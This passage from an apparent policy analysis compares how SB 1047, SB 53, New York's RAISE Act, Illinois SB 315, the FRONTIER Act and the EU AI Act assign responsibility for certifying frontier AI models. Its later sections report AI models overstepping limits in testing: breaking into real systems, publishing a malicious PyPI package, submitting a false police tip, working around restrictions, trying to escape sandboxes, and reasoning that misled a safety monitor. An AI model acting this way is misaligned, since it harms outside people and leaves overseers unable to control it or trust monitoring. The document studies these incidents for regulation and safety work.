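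The bill required the signer to be a chief technology officer or someone more senior, so a company could not have a junior manager sign. But the signer did not have to be the person who approved the release. At OpenAI, for example, the chief technology officer could have signed for a release that the chief executive had approved.

An officer who objected would have had some protection. The bill barred developers from retaliating against employees who told the Attorney General about suspected violations, and it counted corporate officers as employees. But the protection was for reporting a problem, so an officer who refused to sign and told only the chief executive might not have had it.

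### A statement due after release

Under section 22603(h), the first statement was due within 30 days of the developer first making the model available or using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Unlike a batch of medicine, an AI model could therefore have been on the market for a month before an officer signed the statement. If the officer had then discovered that staff had skipped a test, millions of people might already have been using the model. If the company had let people download it, the copies could not have been recalled.

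The bill required the developer to assess the model and put safeguards in place before release. An officer who knew that a signature was due within 30 days after release would also have had good reason to ask about the tests before launch, when gaps were easier to fix. But the bill did not require the developer to have the officer's statement before releasing the model.

The deadline could have fallen before public release, because internal use could also start the 30 days. If engineers had spent two months using a new model for ordinary coding before its launch, the officer's statement would have been due a month before the public got access. Testing did not start the 30 days, so this rule would probably not have required a statement for the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

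After the first statement, the developer had to submit another each year while the model remained in commercial or public use. It did not need a new 30-day statement for a "derivative" of the model, such as a copy combined with other software. The always-on agents that OpenAI added to Astra within weeks of its release would probably have counted as derivatives, so the officer might not have had to address them in a statement for almost a year.

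### If the statement was false but nobody was harmed

In a hypothetical case, a chief technology officer signs a statement that staff ran every biological weapons test in the company's protocol, knowing that they skipped half. An employee tells the Attorney General, but nobody has used the model to hurt anyone.

Under the final bill, the company's largest potential penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a $500 million training run, that meant up to $50 million for a first violation. The penalty would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The company would not have had to pay it for missing tests unless the Attorney General could show that their absence had created such a threat.

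The July draft had no such condition on the civil penalty. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), Anthropic asked for the change, which "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. That assessment seems right for false statements in particular. A certificate is supposed to expose a problem before it causes harm, but a false one would usually have gone unpunished before the harm occurred.

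Even without actual or imminent critical harm, the final text let the Attorney General ask a court to declare that the company had broken the law or to order it to run the missing tests, and seek legal costs. This was somewhat broader than Brookings' reading, which was that the Attorney General could sue only once such harm had happened or was imminent. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, so a court might not have ordered the tests.

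A separate clause banned false or materially misleading statements about a developer's safety protocol, but only if they also broke California's competition and business-practice laws or some other state law, so the Attorney General would have had to prove that violation too.

The officer would have faced even less risk. The bill required the developer to submit the statement, and it set no fine, ban or prison term of its own for the person who signed. It did set civil penalties for outside auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules, for example by lying about a developer's compliance. Those penalties could reach $10 million for a group of related violations, whether or not anyone was harmed.

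Other laws would still have applied. Calvin wrote that the statements followed existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency, and Brookings said perjury had been replaced by California's standard civil liability for lying in such documents. Neither named a statute or gave the size of the penalty. An officer who knowingly lied would have taken a risk whose size was hard to determine from the bill, while one who checked almost nothing and truthfully said so would not have been lying.

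### The dispute over perjury

Y Combinator, which invests in and trains startups, attacked the perjury clause by organising a letter in which startups claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website against the bill and warned that founders could face criminal liability.

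Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the jail claim "categorically false". Wiener replied that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. Brookings agreed, citing California's rule that the defendant must have known the information was false. It added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win them even less often, because intent is hard to prove.

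Wiener was right about perjury, but in the same letter he described the bill's civil liability too narrowly. He told the firms that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Neither the June 5 nor the July 3 draft limited the civil penalty that way.

Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated August 2, makes the most careful case against the clause. The firm accepted that perjury required willfulness and knowledge of the facts, but objected that officers would have to swear to imprecise things, such as the magnitude of harms that a model "may reasonably cause". They would have to decide which dangers to include, and might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote one. Lawyers would then advise them to list every conceivable risk, making the certificate less useful to the government. The firm cited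 research on financial reporting which found that, above a certain level, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

The worry about long lists is convincing, though it would apply to almost any penalty for an incomplete statement. The fear of prison is less convincing, because the vaguer a risk assessment is, the harder it is to prove that the signer knew it was false. Perjury would have been easiest to prove for the description of the officer's own checks. If an officer swore to having read a test report, and the company's records showed that nobody had opened it until a week later, a prosecutor would not need to settle any scientific question about the model.

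Andreessen Horowitz also complained that developers would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury before their products went on sale. This was no longer true of the current draft, because in June legislators had removed the certificate required before training. The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, so it had a financial interest in the outcome, and Calvin's organisation had a stake in defending the bill it sponsored.

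When legislators removed the perjury clause in August, Wiener's side said that opponents had misrepresented it and that civil penalties would be enough to deter lying to the government. Brookings thought the change might not matter much because convictions were so rare. But a threat can influence people even if it is seldom carried out, and an executive who had to sign under penalty of perjury would probably have read the document more carefully. Brookings also reported that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor would misuse the clause. Legislators could have addressed that fear by applying the clause only to the factual parts of the statement. Instead they removed it entirely, and the final bill did not add a civil penalty specifically for a false statement of compliance.

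### The governor's veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amendments by 30 to 9 the next day, according to LegiPlex, a legislative database. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the kind of model the bill covered. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether people were using it in high-risk settings.

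Newsom's veto message does not mention the officer's statement, personal liability or perjury. He wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but did not say whether "bad actors" meant companies or the people who run them. The perjury clause was no longer in the bill, so the veto does not show whether he would have accepted it. The veto is also weak evidence against requiring an officer's signature, because every objection in the message would have applied equally to a bill without one.

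## Who signs under frontier AI laws and bills since SB 1047

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and none requires an executive of the developer to vouch for a model's safety. California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would set federal rules and override large parts of the state laws. When these laws or the bill require a signature, the signer is someone outside the company.

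| Law or bill | Individuals named to the government | Who signs | Who pays for a developer's false statement about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | None | Nobody | The company, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Three contacts | Nobody | The company, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
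| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | Contacts | The lead auditor | The company, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Three contacts | The lead auditor and, for the largest developers, a verification organisation's lead partner | The company, up to $1 million per violation for each day |

### California's SB 53

All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put most of their duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, these large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for carrying it out, but the law does not require those practices to put a particular person in charge. A framework that lets the chief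 executive delegate the release decision, as OpenAI's did, seems to meet this requirement.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Nobody has to sign the report, which can be part of the system card.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. For example, if a company reports that staff ran every planned test for biological weapons risk when they skipped half, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty even though nobody was harmed or in danger. The final version of SB 1047 would not have allowed a penalty in that case. Under SB 53, the company would pay at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual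 revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it, and the executive who approved the false report would pay nothing.

SB 53 makes it harder for executives to say they didn't know. Large developers must have an anonymous channel through which employees who work on serious risks can report dangers or violations. The company must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director the report accuses. If an employee used the channel to report the skipped tests, the chief executive should hear about it within about three months. Prosecutors lacked that kind of proof against HealthSouth's chief executive. But SB 53 contains no offence with which an individual could be charged.

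### New York's RAISE Act

The bill introduced in the New York State Legislature came closer to naming a responsible person than the final law did. It would have required each large developer to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". An outside auditor would have checked every year whether those people had real power, and the lead auditor would have signed the results.

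Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the designated personnel and the audit. Most of its requirements are close to those in SB 53.

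New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with the state before it can develop, release or operate a frontier model there. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and main owners, and a first, second and third contact. The first contact is "responsible for receiving inquiries" from the government, and could be a junior lawyer who has never seen the model's test results. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contacts.

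New York's form only names a person for officials to contact, while a British bank's statement of responsibilities also sets out what the named person answers for. The developer pays a penalty of $1,000 a day for false information in the form, and up to $1 million for a first false statement about catastrophic risk.

New York might still require an executive's signature without passing another law. The Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office decides the form of the disclosure statement, can ask for more information in it, and may consider further reporting requirements that help safety and transparency. The department's cybersecurity rules already make a bank's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer sign a yearly statement on compliance, and officials could try something similar for AI developers. A developer might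 object in court that the Act lets the office collect information, and that making an executive vouch for it is a different kind of duty.

### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). The bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). An auditor's signature was evidently much easier to agree on than the officer's sworn certificate had been in California.

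The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties to follow a framework, publish reports on its models and avoid false statements. If the company has departed from these duties in any important way, the report must describe how and recommend improvements. The lead auditor then signs to certify the results. Like any certificate that a process was followed, this one can be true even if the framework's tests are weak and the model is dangerous.

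The report must also assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out these duties. The audit provisions don't directly require a company to designate anyone, but a company that hasn't should expect criticism. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins expect auditors to ask whether these people have enough authority and resources, and suggest that companies formally appoint a chief AI safety officer or equivalent (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied had no such officer. The company must publish the audit report, and may redact it only for reasons such as trade secrets, security or public safety. Outsiders could therefore learn how the company divides responsibility, although the report doesn't have to name the executives.

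The lead auditor may later find the signature hard to defend. To protect its secrets, a developer can restrict the auditor from taking notes or copying documents, and can require the work to happen on its premises. These precautions are sensible, but if an accident happens two years later and someone asks why the auditor accepted a particular test, the auditor may have no copy of it. The company must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years after that, but this rule doesn't cover the test logs behind the report.

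Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because accounting firms may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The law forbids payment that depends on the audit's result and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who will probably want to be rehired the next year.

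### Outside signers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require two kinds of outside review. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years, and earned more than $50 million, would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, and the lead auditor would sign it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not pass its audit by following a framework that lacks substance.

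The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and over $5 billion in revenue in those three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. It would assess the company, including its internal use of models, at least every six months. It would judge whether the company's controls are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. EU medicines law leaves that kind of judgement to the regulator, not the Qualified Person.

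The organisation's lead partner would sign the assessment and certify four things:

1. The report is accurate and leaves out nothing material.
2. The organisation was qualified to do the work.
3. It has no conflicts of interest.
4. The assessment followed the government's rules.

The partner would not be certifying that the model is safe. A report that finds the company's controls dangerously weak can be perfectly accurate.

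Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to describe in writing how it has responded or plans to respond to the recommendations. The lead partner would then have seven days to sign an opinion on whether the response is adequate. By day 30, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary, with the opinion and the lead partner's name, email address and telephone number. The bill does not require a name, contact details or a signature from whoever at the company decided how to respond.

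The system would reflect changes better than a yearly certificate. If a model develops new abilities or the developer alters it, and the organisation concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. A change like the always-on agents that OpenAI added to Astra soon after release could lead to such a report.

### What the developer's own officers would face

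The bill would not require any officer of a developer to sign, certify or attest to anything. Developers would have to file the same three contacts as in New York, and a company that gave false information in that filing would pay $10,000 a day. The company would also pay for false statements in its reports on models and its responses to assessments.

Individuals could go to prison only for defying an order from the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could order a company to suspend or restrict work on a model, its release or its internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or wilfully directed someone else to break it, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day could also apply, including to anyone who knew about the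 order and helped the company defy it.

If the Secretary orders a company to switch off a model and the chief executive tells staff to keep it running, prosecutors should find it fairly easy to prove what the chief executive knew, because the order describes the danger and what the company must do. But the threat of prosecution begins only after the government has found the danger, so it gives executives no reason to look for one earlier.

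Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a government agency. An executive who put a lie in a report to the Commerce Department could therefore be prosecuted without having signed it. But it would be hard to show who was responsible for an unsigned document that many people drafted.

### The verification organisation's near-immunity

The bill would make the lead partner's licensed organisation immune from lawsuits, under federal and state law, over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it has assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the organisation caused by "willful misconduct".

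Suppose a verification organisation finds a developer's safeguards adequate, and criminals then use the developer's model to shut down hospitals across several states, killing 60 patients and causing $2 billion in damage. The hospitals could not recover any of their financial losses from the organisation, even if its partner knew the report was false. The patients' families could sue, but they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law protecting makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That definition requires an intentional act for a wrongful purpose, without justification and in disregard of an obvious and very great risk, so carelessness is not nearly enough.

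Two further rules would make the families' case harder. An organisation that followed the bill's requirements and the government's guidance cannot, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct. The families also could not demand the organisation's internal documents until the court had resolved any motion to dismiss the case, although an email in which the partner admitted to doubts may be the only evidence that could prevent dismissal.

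The immunity seems to apply only above the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. If the attack had closed a single hospital for a week, that hospital could perhaps have sued the organisation under ordinary state law, so the organisation would be more exposed to lawsuits over a small disaster than over a catastrophe.

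There is a reasonable case for some protection from liability. A firm that charges a few million dollars for an assessment could not pay billions in damages, and might not find an insurer to cover them. Without protection, it might be that no firms would apply for a licence, or only those with too little money to be worth suing. But Congress could address this by capping damages, so that a careless organisation would still have to pay something.

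The government would still have to revoke the organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate controls, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Losing the licence would be a severe punishment for a firm that only verifies models. The rule also gives the firm a reason to list every weakness it can think of, so that it can later point to the right one. Andreessen Horowitz had the same worry about the risk assessments that officers would have sworn to under SB 1047.

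The bill also forbids the organisation to knowingly misrepresent anything material in its reports but, unlike SB 1047, sets no fine for reviewers who lie. The immunity clause covers "an IVO", meaning the organisation, and doesn't mention the lead partner who signs, so a court might have to decide whether a family could sue the partner instead. The auditors who do the yearly compliance audits get no immunity unless they are also licensed organisations.

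The FRONTIER Act oddly requires a signature from the lead partner, who cannot stop a release, but none from the chief executive, who can. The partner's organisation must, however, alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

### The effect on state laws

If the FRONTIER Act passed as written, states would probably be unable to add the missing requirement for an executive's signature. The bill would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. An officer's statement about risk, like the one in SB 1047, appears to be the sort of disclosure that states could no longer require. They could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers,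 such as those against fraud.

The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although a member could reintroduce it.

### Signatures under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a signed declaration for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for loans, but not for frontier models as such. The provider (usually the company that developed the system) must draw up an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system complies with the Act. Under Annex V, the declaration must include the signatory's name, function and signature, and the name of the company they sign for.

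The declaration closely follows the one for medical devices. An individual signs it and gives their job title, but it must also state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility". If the declaration is false, the company is responsible under the Act. The Act doesn't specify how senior the signer must be or what they should have checked, so a company could have a compliance manager with no say over the launch sign it.

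General-purpose models such as Astra come under a separate chapter of the Act, which requires no declaration of conformity. Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice. Companies that join are called "signatories", but they sign as companies, and no executive certifies a model. Under the code's safety chapter, they should divide responsibility for severe risks among their senior managers and board, and write a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable. A company that did both would have a written safety argument and an executive in charge of the risk. For an executive certification, it would only need to have that executive sign the argument.

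### Proposals that come closer to a personal certificate

In 2025, Anthropic similarly proposed that the law should require large developers to identify a corporate officer responsible for their safety framework, and to confirm before releasing a model that they had implemented the framework. This confirmation would come before release, unlike the statement in SB 1047, and would be a personal certificate if the same officer had to sign it.

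More recent proposals pay less attention to individuals. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. None addresses executives' personal responsibility, but the inside evaluators could still affect executives who sign certifications. Amodei wants these evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, so they might hear about a skipped test long before an annual auditor would, and could contradict an executive who claimed that everything had gone to plan.

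Senate negotiators are working on a different idea, a duty of care requiring AI companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under the reported draft, the government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in court. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether executives would have duties of their own. Even without them, the company's duty of care would supply the kind of rule needed to support a personal duty like the one on Britain's senior managers.

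### Auditor or executive

An auditor is usually better placed than an executive to say whether a company kept its promises. The audit team did not build the model and should have nothing to gain from its launch. It also has time to read records that a chief executive would never open. If only an executive signs, the person vouching for the tests may be the one who most wants the model released. An auditor who has worked for several developers can also recognise when one tests less thoroughly than the others.

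The main weakness of relying on a yearly audit is that a developer can release several models between one audit and the next. Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act requires anyone to sign before a release. If an auditor discovers in December that staff skipped a test in March, the auditor can only record it, and millions of people may have been using the model for months. An executive who had to sign in March could have asked about the test and delayed the launch by a week.

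Executives also decide how long testing lasts and how much computing power goes to monitoring, while auditors can only describe those decisions. If OpenAI's framework did not require monitoring in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, a compliance auditor would have had no violation to report.

An auditor's signature might even make executives less careful. A favourable report from a licensed verification organisation would give a chief executive a much better excuse to ask no further questions than the supplier's letter gave TSB's technology chief. The law would therefore need to specify what an executive must do beyond reading the report.

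Sarbanes-Oxley requires both a certificate from executives and an outside auditor's opinion, at least for the largest companies. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act have adopted only the outside audit. The simplest place to add an executive's certificate would be the developer's written response, due 14 days after each assessment under the FRONTIER Act. For example, the chief executive could sign a statement that the company has made two of the recommended changes, will make another by March 1, and rejects the last for stated reasons. A chief executive controls the budget for those changes and can easily find out whether staff have made them. The verification organisation would then check the response within a week. The chief executive would still sign only about twice a year, so Congress would have to require a similar statement before each major release if it wanted the signature to affect the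 decision to launch.

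## Whether an executive can truthfully certify a general-purpose model as safe

A law that made the chief executive sign before each release would have to settle what the chief executive can honestly say. The simplest statement would be that the model is safe. Companies already say something close to this without a signature. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its launch announcement in June, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". A sceptic could argue that no executive can truthfully certify such a claim:

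1. A model is safe only if it is safe in every use the developer could foresee.
2. Tests before release cover a tiny share of those uses.
3. A model may behave differently in a test than in real use.
4. After release, people find new uses and the developer changes the safeguards.
5. So nobody can know at release that the model is safe, and an executive who certifies it claims knowledge that nobody has.

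Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also chairs three technology companies, argued in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) that to certify a general-purpose model as safe, a developer would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools not yet invented. He would keep tests as a baseline but rely mainly on continuous, independent assessment of how models behave in use.

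### What "safe" means

The sceptic's definition of "safe" is too strict. Regulators authorise medicines that kill a few patients if the benefits are large enough, and SB 1047 would have banned releases only where the risk of critical harm was "unreasonable". Anthropic can't have meant that Fable 5 was harmless in every use either, since it acknowledged in the same announcement that releasing such a capable model carried risks.

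If "safe" means that the risk is acceptably low, an executive doesn't have to foresee everything. But someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The executive also still needs a decent estimate of the risk, so the limits of testing matter under either definition.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose staff send a model 100,000 requests for help with a cyberattack and it refuses them all. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n.

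For 100,000 clean trials, the limit is 3 failures per 100,000 requests. If users send 10 million requests of this kind a day, the test results are consistent with up to 300 failures a day, though the true number could be zero. Staff would need 30 million clean trials to lower the limit to one failure a day, and about 11 billion to lower it to one a year.

Rare failures are also easy to miss in testing. If a model fails once in a million requests, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 tests will find no failures, but a model that handles ten million requests a day will fail about ten times a day.

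Whether 300 failures a day would be acceptable depends on how serious they are. Society might tolerate 300 fragments of crude malware, but even one complete, working plan for a pandemic virus would be unacceptable. A certificate that reported only a failure rate would not show how serious the failures were.

### Why attackers break the calculation

The rule of three assumes that testers draw their trials independently and at random from the requests that users will send. But someone who wants to do harm chooses requests deliberately, trying hundreds of wordings, keeping the one that works and perhaps sharing it with others.

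If one wording in a billion gets past the safeguards, a random sample of 100,000 requests has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. But an attacker who finds that wording may succeed with nearly every request, so a clean test record would provide almost no evidence of how well the safeguards work against that attacker.

In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) published case studies of groups that had abused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Developers try to find flaws in their safeguards before abusers do by paying people to attack them. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company runs bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) and looks for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat the safeguards on many different questions.

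Adversarial testing measures how much skill and effort an attack takes, and an executive can truthfully report the result. For example, they could certify that 20 experienced testers spent 500 hours on the model without getting a usable answer about nerve agents. But they couldn't calculate a failure rate from that result or rule out that a better team would succeed next month.

### What the tests missed in 2026

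Tests can also miss failures that happen without anyone trying to cause them. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 (the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted) published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

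Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one and thinks other gaps are likely.

The company described milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. Its models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data restricted by a token or fee, and used link shorteners to bypass a web tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

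In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site after staff asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it can't finish a task.

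These cases strongly support the claim that tests sample too few situations, because nobody was attacking the models and the tasks were fairly ordinary. They are much weaker evidence that the risk was unacceptable, since Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and none of the actions came near a catastrophe. A spam tip would not have proved an executive wrong for certifying a low risk of mass casualties, but it would have made it harder to defend a certification that the model was "safe for general use."

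Changing a model's tools can make earlier safety test results unreliable. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on computer-use tasks and found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations, The Decoder reported. Good results in chat were therefore poor evidence that the model would be safe when operating a computer. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had similar problems.

### Whether models behave differently under test

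Sceptics usually fear that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Evidence from 2026 suggests that a model may also mistake real use for a test. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it was on the real internet. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from several points in the transcript and made those signs clearer. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

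The researchers then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after stating that the setting was fake, which it was. A test can therefore make a model look more dangerous, or safer, than it would be in real use. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all three figures.

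Mythos 5's measured rate of misbehaviour depends on the test. It tried to get out of its restricted environment in about 60% of runs in one set of tests, but never attacked Hugging Face in a simplified copy of the OpenAI incident. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. AISI's researchers were unsure when the model understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). An executive could truthfully certify any of these figures along with the test conditions, but none of them measures how often the model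 would fail in public use.

A developer might reply, with some justification, that the model is only one layer of protection. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers, separate programs that block suspicious activity, would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. If one safeguard lets through 300 dangerous answers a day and another catches 99% of them, three get through.

But that calculation works only if the layers fail independently. Anthropic also tried a monitor that uses another AI model to review transcripts, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. When researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning contained the mistaken claim that the internet was simulated, which had misled the monitor as well. An executive who multiplied the two failure rates would therefore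 have badly underestimated the risk.

### Changes after release

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 with deliberately strict safeguards and said it would work on false alarms. By August 7, it had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The change may well have been sensible, but a certificate from June would have described safeguards that the company no longer used two months later.

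Even on launch day, a certificate has to specify which safeguards it covers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Models and safeguards do change, but this is mainly a reason to date the certificate and specify the configuration it covers. Bad brakes in October don't show that a mechanic lied when he passed the car in March. The law could require a new certificate whenever the company significantly loosens a safeguard or gives the model new tools. New uses that customers invent are harder to cover, since the company may not hear of them until something goes wrong. For those uses, an executive can certify only that staff are watching for problems and have a way to respond.

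### Comparison with a batch of medicine

A Qualified Person can certify tablets in firm language partly because a laboratory can measure them against an approved specification. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposed approving frontier models roughly as US regulators approve aircraft designs, identified two obstacles to doing the same for AI: writing a complete list of requirements for release, and designing reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. Both obstacles remain, and Anthropic's September assessment described it as an open research problem to build tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use.

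A factory makes each batch of tablets by the same method, so the tested tablets are good evidence about the others, and earlier batches are good evidence about the next. Copies of a model are more uniform than tablets because they are identical files. With models, the variation comes from what people do with the copies and how much the training changes from one model to the next.

Anthropic, for example, trained one version of Mythos 5 with some impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure, and another version without them. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. A medicine manufacturer might have had to ask the regulator before making a lasting change to its process.

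The executive would also have to take over the regulator's job of weighing benefits against harms, with a financial interest in the answer.

Part of an AI release resembles a batch of medicine, though. An engineer can check that the model files on the company's servers match the tested files, and that the safeguards are running with the same settings as in testing. This check would catch the mistake if the company accidentally released Mythos 5.2 to the public instead of Fable 5.2. An executive could certify the match as firmly as a Qualified Person certifies a tablet's ingredients.

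### Narrower claims that could be true

An executive could certify that a model did not reach a danger threshold in specified tests. Anthropic uses two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for the ability to help make known weapons and CB-2 for the ability to help make new ones. In November 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Part of the evidence came from expert teams who used the model on difficult research tasks, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5.

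Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews the technical reports on major models, agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but called such judgements "a function of vibes". He wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. He also rejected Anthropic's judgement that the model had not crossed a separate threshold for automated research. He cited an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

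Mowshowitz's complaint shows where a certificate could go wrong. Anyone with the score sheets can check that no report scored above 3, but whether the model is below CB-2 is a judgement on which well-informed people can disagree. If the company had announced beforehand that a score of 5 would count as reaching the threshold, that judgement would be almost as easy to check as the scores, though this wouldn't show that 5 was the right number.

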